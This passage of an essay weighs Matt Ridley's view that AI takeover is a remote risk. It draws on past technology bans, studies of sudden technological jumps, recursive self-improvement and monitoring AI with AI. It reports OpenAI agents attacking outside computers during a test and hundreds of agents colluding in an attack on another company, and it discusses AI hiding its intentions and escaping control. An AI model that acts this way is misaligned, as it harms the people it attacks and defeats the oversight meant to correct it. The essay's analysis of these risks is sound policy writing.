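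Europe's bans on GM crops are local, and some countries have kept them for decades while others grew the crops. A few restraints have held almost everywhere. Dozens of countries forbid human reproductive cloning, and nobody has produced a cloned child that other scientists could verify, although scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in the 1990s and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. Restraint has also mostly held for heritable gene editing, which changes DNA that a child will pass on to its own children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, leading researchers called for a worldwide moratorium, and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. This restraint may not last, since American start-ups have begun working towards edited babies.

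The 1972 ban on biological weapons is the closest parallel to an AI treaty because governments wanted the weapons. The convention provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed bad meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Most countries still didn't develop biological weapons, so the treaty may have reduced the number of programmes even though it failed to stop the largest. If an AI treaty had no inspections, countries could cheat in the same way, though large data centres are harder to hide than germ laboratories.

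Cloned babies have few buyers, and armies have other weapons. That makes these restraints weaker evidence for AI, which companies and armies badly want.

### The technologies missing from the book

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, challenged the idea that valuable technologies are unstoppable in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Her examples of technologies people have slowed or avoided include nuclear power, much medical research, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. She also questioned whether AI developers are in an arms race. If a powerful system would probably escape its makers' control, building it first is no advantage, and each competitor has a selfish reason to hold back. Competitors will act on that reason only if they believe in the danger.

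In *Paths Untaken*, also from 2022, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that technological restraint is more common than people think, because they remember the technologies that succeeded and forget abandoned ones, which often leave little trace. It is hard to tell, though, how many of the abandoned technologies would have worked. A project may end because of fear, cost, lack of demand or bad engineering, and often for several of these reasons at once.

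The same problem limits what Ridley's histories can prove. Suppose a hundred feasible technologies all met resistance and forty never appeared. A historian who wrote about twenty of the survivors would find that resistance had failed in every case, and would find the same if only five had never appeared. Ridley does accept that such losses exist. In the 2018 lecture he used the economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the seen and the unseen to describe the harm done by blocking an innovation, saying that people notice what a new product does wrong but never see the benefits of one that regulators stopped.

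### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued in 2023 that a pause might become permanent. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. One of his examples was Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power stations for three months in 2011 and eventually closed every station in the country.

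Barnett gave two reasons why an AI pause could go the same way. First, nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, since it might hide its intentions, so a pause that requires proof may never end. Second, chips would accumulate during the pause, so developers could make a sudden leap when it ended, and governments that foresaw this would be reluctant to end it. As computing got cheaper, enforcing the pause would need ever closer surveillance, and Barnett feared that it would eventually require something like a global police state.

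The German example is weaker than it looks, because an earlier government had already decided to give up nuclear power and Angela Merkel's had only recently postponed the closures. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which Barnett also cites as one that became a treaty, collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing, two years before the treaty. His point about proof is stronger. The recombinant DNA pause ended quickly because scientists could agree on safety rules and then test them. An AI pause would need an equally practical condition for ending, such as passing specified tests, but researchers do not yet agree on which tests would be enough.

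Like the fear of a long investment slump, Barnett's fear contradicts the claim that a pause would be futile.

### Ridley's exception for viruses

Ridley wants tighter regulation of gain-of-function research on viruses. In a 2023 article in The Spectator Australia, written three weeks after an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, he complained that the world was in a "moral panic" about AI while hardly debating this research. He called the danger of an AI going rogue a "still fairly remote risk". He argued that viruses were a far more immediate danger because Covid had probably started in a laboratory in Wuhan, though scientists still dispute this and many think the virus came from animals on sale at a market. He admitted to being "in a strange position", since he usually argues that regulation stifles innovation far more often than it encourages it.

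He also feared deliberate misuse. Whatever its origin, Covid had shown hostile governments and criminals how much damage a virus could do. He described a secret private laboratory in Reedley, California, where an official found a thousand genetically engineered mice and samples labelled as dangerous viruses. He noted that the United States did not oversee privately funded research of this kind.

Ridley has not softened his view. In a column from the winter of 2025–26, he wrote that the Wuhan laboratory had reported more risky experiments on bat viruses at low safety levels. He compared this to a military team that accidentally kills millions in a nuclear exercise and then repeats the exercise with fewer safeguards.

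American policy has moved toward Ridley's position. In 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and in July 2026 the White House approved a permanent policy. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition. The policy bars federal money for seven kinds of experiment, including any that would make a germ spread more easily or bring back an extinct one. An independent board will review doubtful cases. Officials planned to put the policy into effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. It does not yet cover privately funded work, though a government group will consider how to control that too.

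The new policy has drawn objections that Ridley usually makes. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research used to detect and treat illness. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, about 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 remain on hold, and roughly half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In the same report, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

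### What separates viruses from rice

People have eaten GM crops for about thirty years without any proven damage to their health, while a laboratory may have started a pandemic that killed millions. That evidence seems to separate the two cases, but Ridley says the virus research would be dangerous even if Covid began elsewhere. He would therefore restrict it because of the harm it might do, which is the precautionary reasoning he attacks in other fields.

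He also points out that only governments would pay for such work and that "no venture capitalist would touch it". Ending the experiments would then mean withdrawing a subsidy, which fits his dislike of state direction. By this reasoning, AI would not be restricted, because private investors pay for most of its development. But who funds research is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and the Reedley laboratory was private.

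The size of the worst case best explains Ridley's position. Farmers can stop planting a rice variety that turns out badly, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread, so trial and error is too dangerous a way to learn about viruses.

Under that rule, the most powerful AI systems should be treated like the viruses if they could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Ridley's only stated reason for treating them differently was that the risk was remote. That judgement was reasonable in 2023 but is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have attacked outside computers during a test, although no AI accident has done damage on the scale of a pandemic. The comparison gives more support to narrow limits on the riskiest systems, such as Lord Hunt's proposed ban on superintelligence. It doesn't support halting AI in general, since Ridley wants to restrict only one small part of virology.

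The two risks have also begun to overlap. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* reports that Stanford researchers have used AI to design new viruses that kill the bacterium *E. coli*. A former US health official told Axios that AI helps people with limited experience carry out experiments successfully. Making a virus that attacks humans is still much harder and takes a lot of manual laboratory work. For now the US government treats the two technologies differently, as Ridley did in 2023. Its policy bans funding for dangerous virus experiments but only sets up a group to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

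## Whether superintelligence could arrive suddenly or as a single system

Two arguments support Ridley's 2023 view that a rogue AI was only a remote risk. One is that AI, like other technologies, will improve in small steps, leaving people time to respond. The other is that there will be many AIs, which will keep one another in check as species do.

### The case for small steps

Amar Bhidé, a Columbia University professor who writes about innovation, made an argument similar to Ridley's in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI* (2024). He argued that transformative technologies, from steam engines to antibiotics, develop through a "protracted, massively multiplayer game" that nobody commands. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after an IBM researcher's first chess program. Bhidé treated the atomic bomb as an exception because a government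 at war rushed to build it. He expected courts and police to adapt to AI as they had to earlier inventions.

Bhidé also denied that language models were a discontinuity, partly because of his own experience with ChatGPT. When he tried it in December 2022, he found that checking its answers took more time than using it saved, and he dreaded the software such systems would write. This part of his case now looks weak, since by September 2026 many companies had AI writing nearly all their code, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out. But his general argument stands, because a technology can improve gradually and still improve far more than he expected.

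Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They treat inventing AI methods, building products that use them and getting people to adopt those products as separate stages, each with its own speed limit. A hospital, for example, can buy access to a new model in a day but may need years to learn where the model fails, change how doctors work and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject "fast takeoff", in which AI improves so quickly that it soon leaves people far behind, and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

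Limits on how quickly organisations can adopt AI are a good reason to doubt that it will replace most office workers next year, but they offer much less protection against an attack. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works. They had human attackers in mind, but the same would be true of a hostile AI.

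In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far better than the best humans at almost every mental task, and the world will then change radically within a few years. Slow adoption counts against the third claim but has little bearing on the first two, and a system might escape human control even if the third is false.

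### How small steps can end in a jump

Ridley's photographs of Fifth Avenue showed how abruptly a gradually improving technology can displace an old one. He gave newer examples on Beauty at Work in 2025, while advising inventors to look for small improvements instead of trying to be disruptors. He described computer chips and the internet as cases of "inch-by-inch" improvement, and then said that at a certain point digital photography "blows Kodak out of the water". Smartphones did the same to Nokia, whose own phones had displaced landlines.

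Aeroplanes, one of Ridley's favourite examples, show how this happens. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner a few years later. It had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic, because it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes then gradually gained speed and range. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing, about four times as fast as the best liner. At the rate ships had been improving, they would have taken about 350 more years to reach that speed.

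Something similar could happen with AI. A system that can do nine-tenths of a researcher's job still needs the researcher. If a slightly better version can do the last tenth, its owner can run thousands of copies day and night.

Grace and her colleagues looked for such jumps in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). They examined 38 trends in 21 areas, such as the height of the tallest building and the energy of particle accelerators. For each trend, they used the past rate of progress to calculate how many years early each new record came. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in the five years after the last record, it made a hundred years of progress in five, which they would count as a jump of 95 years.

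Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a hundred years or more. Many of those jumps appear in patchy records where the earlier trend is unclear. Only ten events produced a jump of over a century that clearly departed from the earlier trend, among them the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first intercontinental missile and the atomic bomb. Chemical explosives had become about four times as powerful by weight over a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

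These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain them. Even so, the average trend had a large, clear jump only about once in a thousand years, which would give any one measure a 2% chance of a jump over two decades. Jumps were more common in single features, such as the size of a ship, than in overall performance. For example, the *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years. Nuño Sempere separately looked at 50 technologies in *a prior for technological discontinuities* and judged that 12 had seen a big discontinuity. So big jumps are unusual, but they happen too often for Ridley's general rule to exclude one in AI.

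The survey also suggests that progress can be faster after a jump. In 15 of the trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. After the discovery of a new family of superconductors in the 1980s, for example, the record temperature went from rising less than half a degree a year to rising nearly six. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

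Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess and image recognition, had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. But people on the losing side may learn little from a smooth trend. The best chess programs' ratings climbed steadily from 1984 to 2018, yet Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it the next year. Top players could still compete with computers for roughly another decade, which supports the gradualists. In a contest with AI over something more important than chess, people might not get as many chances.

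### The pace of AI in 2026

Some recent AI progress has looked sudden. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

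The rise doesn't prove a discontinuity. A new test has no long record to compare it with, and two scores eight months apart can't show whether it came in one jump or several. Models may have been improving at the necessary skills for some time before they could finish a puzzle and earn points, much as the early planes improved before any could cross an ocean. But anyone who saw the March scores and expected slow progress was badly wrong within the year. Eight months is also a short time to pass a law, let alone negotiate a treaty.

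METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speedup. They tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI's help, and they saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

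Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the researchers include other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

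Doubling the pace of progress would not count as a jump by the standard of the AI Impacts survey, because a company that makes two years' progress in one is only a year ahead of its trend. But the survey measures jumps in years of past progress, and AI now changes so much in a year that a two-year jump could matter more than a century's jump in the length of bridges. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the previous ARC test in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it eighteen months later.

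### When AI does the research

Ridley's theory is about human inventors, whose exchanges and experiments take time. When the host of Beauty at Work asked him whether AI might erode people's capacity to innovate, he replied, "It's going to do the innovating for us". He was joking, but if AI does take over innovation, his histories will be a poor guide to how fast it can happen.

Ridley's theory even gives a reason to expect innovation to accelerate. If innovation comes from many minds exchanging and testing ideas, adding a huge number of artificial minds that work around the clock should produce more of it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that people might soon build a system able to develop its own successor. The successor could then develop a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement.

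Progress in small steps might not prevent superintelligence from arriving suddenly. Suppose each generation of AI is only modestly better than the last but halves the time needed to build the next. If the first generation takes 12 months, the second takes 6 and the third takes 3. The first three take 21 months in total, and the next seven all arrive within the following three months. Somebody reading about AI in the newspaper would see nearly two years of ordinary progress and then a sudden jump, even though no single step was large.

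Research may not speed up like that, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Computer chips are the obvious precedent. Engineers also needed each generation of chips to make the next, and progress stayed roughly steady. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated in 2020 that keeping it steady took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research gets harder at the same rate as AI gets better at it, each generation in the example would take 12 months. Unlike chips, though, AI might supply the extra researchers, as long as there is enough computing power to run them and their experiments.

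Narayanan has revised his view of recursive self-improvement. In earlier remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, he said that he and Kapoor did not expect it to be an exception to the usual patterns. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says instead that their framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. He still doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

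In September Narayanan explained why he does not think an intelligence explosion is close. Companies where AI writes nearly all the code ship software only moderately faster, and they still need their engineers. He expects the same in research, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people keeping the essential work in between, which is hard to specify. He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control. He thinks a loop with no people in it could break that control, and that such a loop is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. This is an exception to his earlier position that AI safety needed no extraordinary steps. His reassurance therefore depends partly on companies keeping people involved, whether by choice or because they have to.

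### "It's not it. It's them"

In *Among The Machines, Not Within The Machines*, a short essay for the website Edge, Ridley (2015) began his argument about AI takeover with the claim that human intelligence owes its power to cooperation. Thousands of people help to make a pencil, for example, and none of them knows how to make one alone. He therefore expected machine intelligence to make the most difference among machines connected in networks, and suggested that blockchains might lead to its most radical forms. Instead, the advances of the following decade came mainly from training very large individual models, although companies now often set many copies to work together.

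His worries about AI since then have mostly been about other things. In a September 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, he said that some aspects of generative AI "spooked" him. Chatbots make things up, and if developers train new chatbots on that output, the errors could compound. He called this a possible "technology death spiral", but doubted that it would happen.

In 2025 Ridley told Beauty at Work that AI could turn malevolent, but that people who feared a takeover "don't understand evolution". He said that evolution is competitive and that harmful viruses and parasites cause trouble without taking over the world. He expected a diversity of AIs, some malevolent and others much more benevolent, and saw no reason why a malevolent one should become a monopolist.

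Ridley made the same point in his 2026 London talk, saying "It's not it. It's them." According to the Rational Optimist Society, which he founded, he predicted "a whole ecosystem of different species of AI" and said that viruses and great white sharks are always trying to kill us but never win.

The present state of the industry partly supports Ridley, because no company is far ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). But a lead of a few months becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. If the pace doubles, a six-month lead gives a company the same advantage that a one-year lead gave before.

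### One species did win

The comparison with nature is weak because one species, humans, did take over. Sharks kill a handful of people a year, while people kill tens of millions of sharks. Humans and their livestock outweigh all the world's wild mammals by more than twenty to one. Ridley himself calls humanity "world-dominating" in the Edge essay. He attributes its success to exchange and specialisation, adding that Neanderthals had huge brains but stayed at the mercy of their surroundings. If cooperation let humans dominate the rest of nature, he needs to explain why cooperating AIs could not dominate humans.

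Competition is supposed to be that reason. In *New Podcast*, an introduction to an interview with Ridley, McBride writes that hostile agents fail because they have to compete for the same resources. But members of a species compete largely because each has its own genes and offspring to look after. Copies of one AI model have the same software and may have the same aims, so a million copies can look like an ecosystem but behave more like one very large organisation. (Copies can also compete, as when opponents in a lawsuit each use a copy of the same model.) METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep apart, joined in an attack on another company. That looks more like the cooperation in Ridley's 2015 essay than the rivalry in his later talks.

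Different companies' models may also be less diverse than different species, since developers train them by similar methods on much of the same text. The models may therefore share faults. Narayanan also worries that researchers who all use similar models will end up with similar ideas.

Even real rivalry among AIs might not protect people. AIs may compete for electricity, land and money, which people also need. Rivalry between stronger powers can protect a weaker group for as long as the rivals stay evenly matched and find that group useful. For decades the Iroquois in North America kept much of their independence by playing Britain and France against each other, but they lost that advantage when Britain drove France out in the 1760s. In the 1880s the rival European powers settled their disputes in Africa by dividing up the continent.

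The comparison with viruses is also doubtful because viruses need living hosts, which have had millions of years to evolve defences against them. AI depends on people too at present, because they run its power stations and make its chips. That dependence is a better reason for calm than competition is, but it would weaken if AI and robots took over the work.

### Using AI to catch AI

Ridley relies on more than competition. McBride sums up his thesis as "Use an AI to catch an AI." The idea is practical, and developers already use models to monitor other models. People deal with human criminals the same way, by paying other people to catch them.

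For one AI to keep another in check, it must be reliable and must not side with the system it is watching. It needs access to that system's activity, even inside the company that built it and before any release, and someone must act on its warnings in time. Defence must also be feasible at a reasonable cost, which is not guaranteed. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the danger from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They want governments to spend heavily on defences spread across society, and complain that governments have been reluctant to do so. Because this balance depends on public spending and access to company systems, it falls short of a self-regulating ecosystem.

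The monitoring AI also has to be nearly as capable as the system it monitors, or it may not be able to interpret that system's behavior. This is easy to arrange while AI improves slowly and several companies have similarly capable systems. If one system pulled far ahead, only weaker models or copies of that system would be left to monitor it. Ridley's remedy therefore works best if he is right that no AI will get far ahead of the others.
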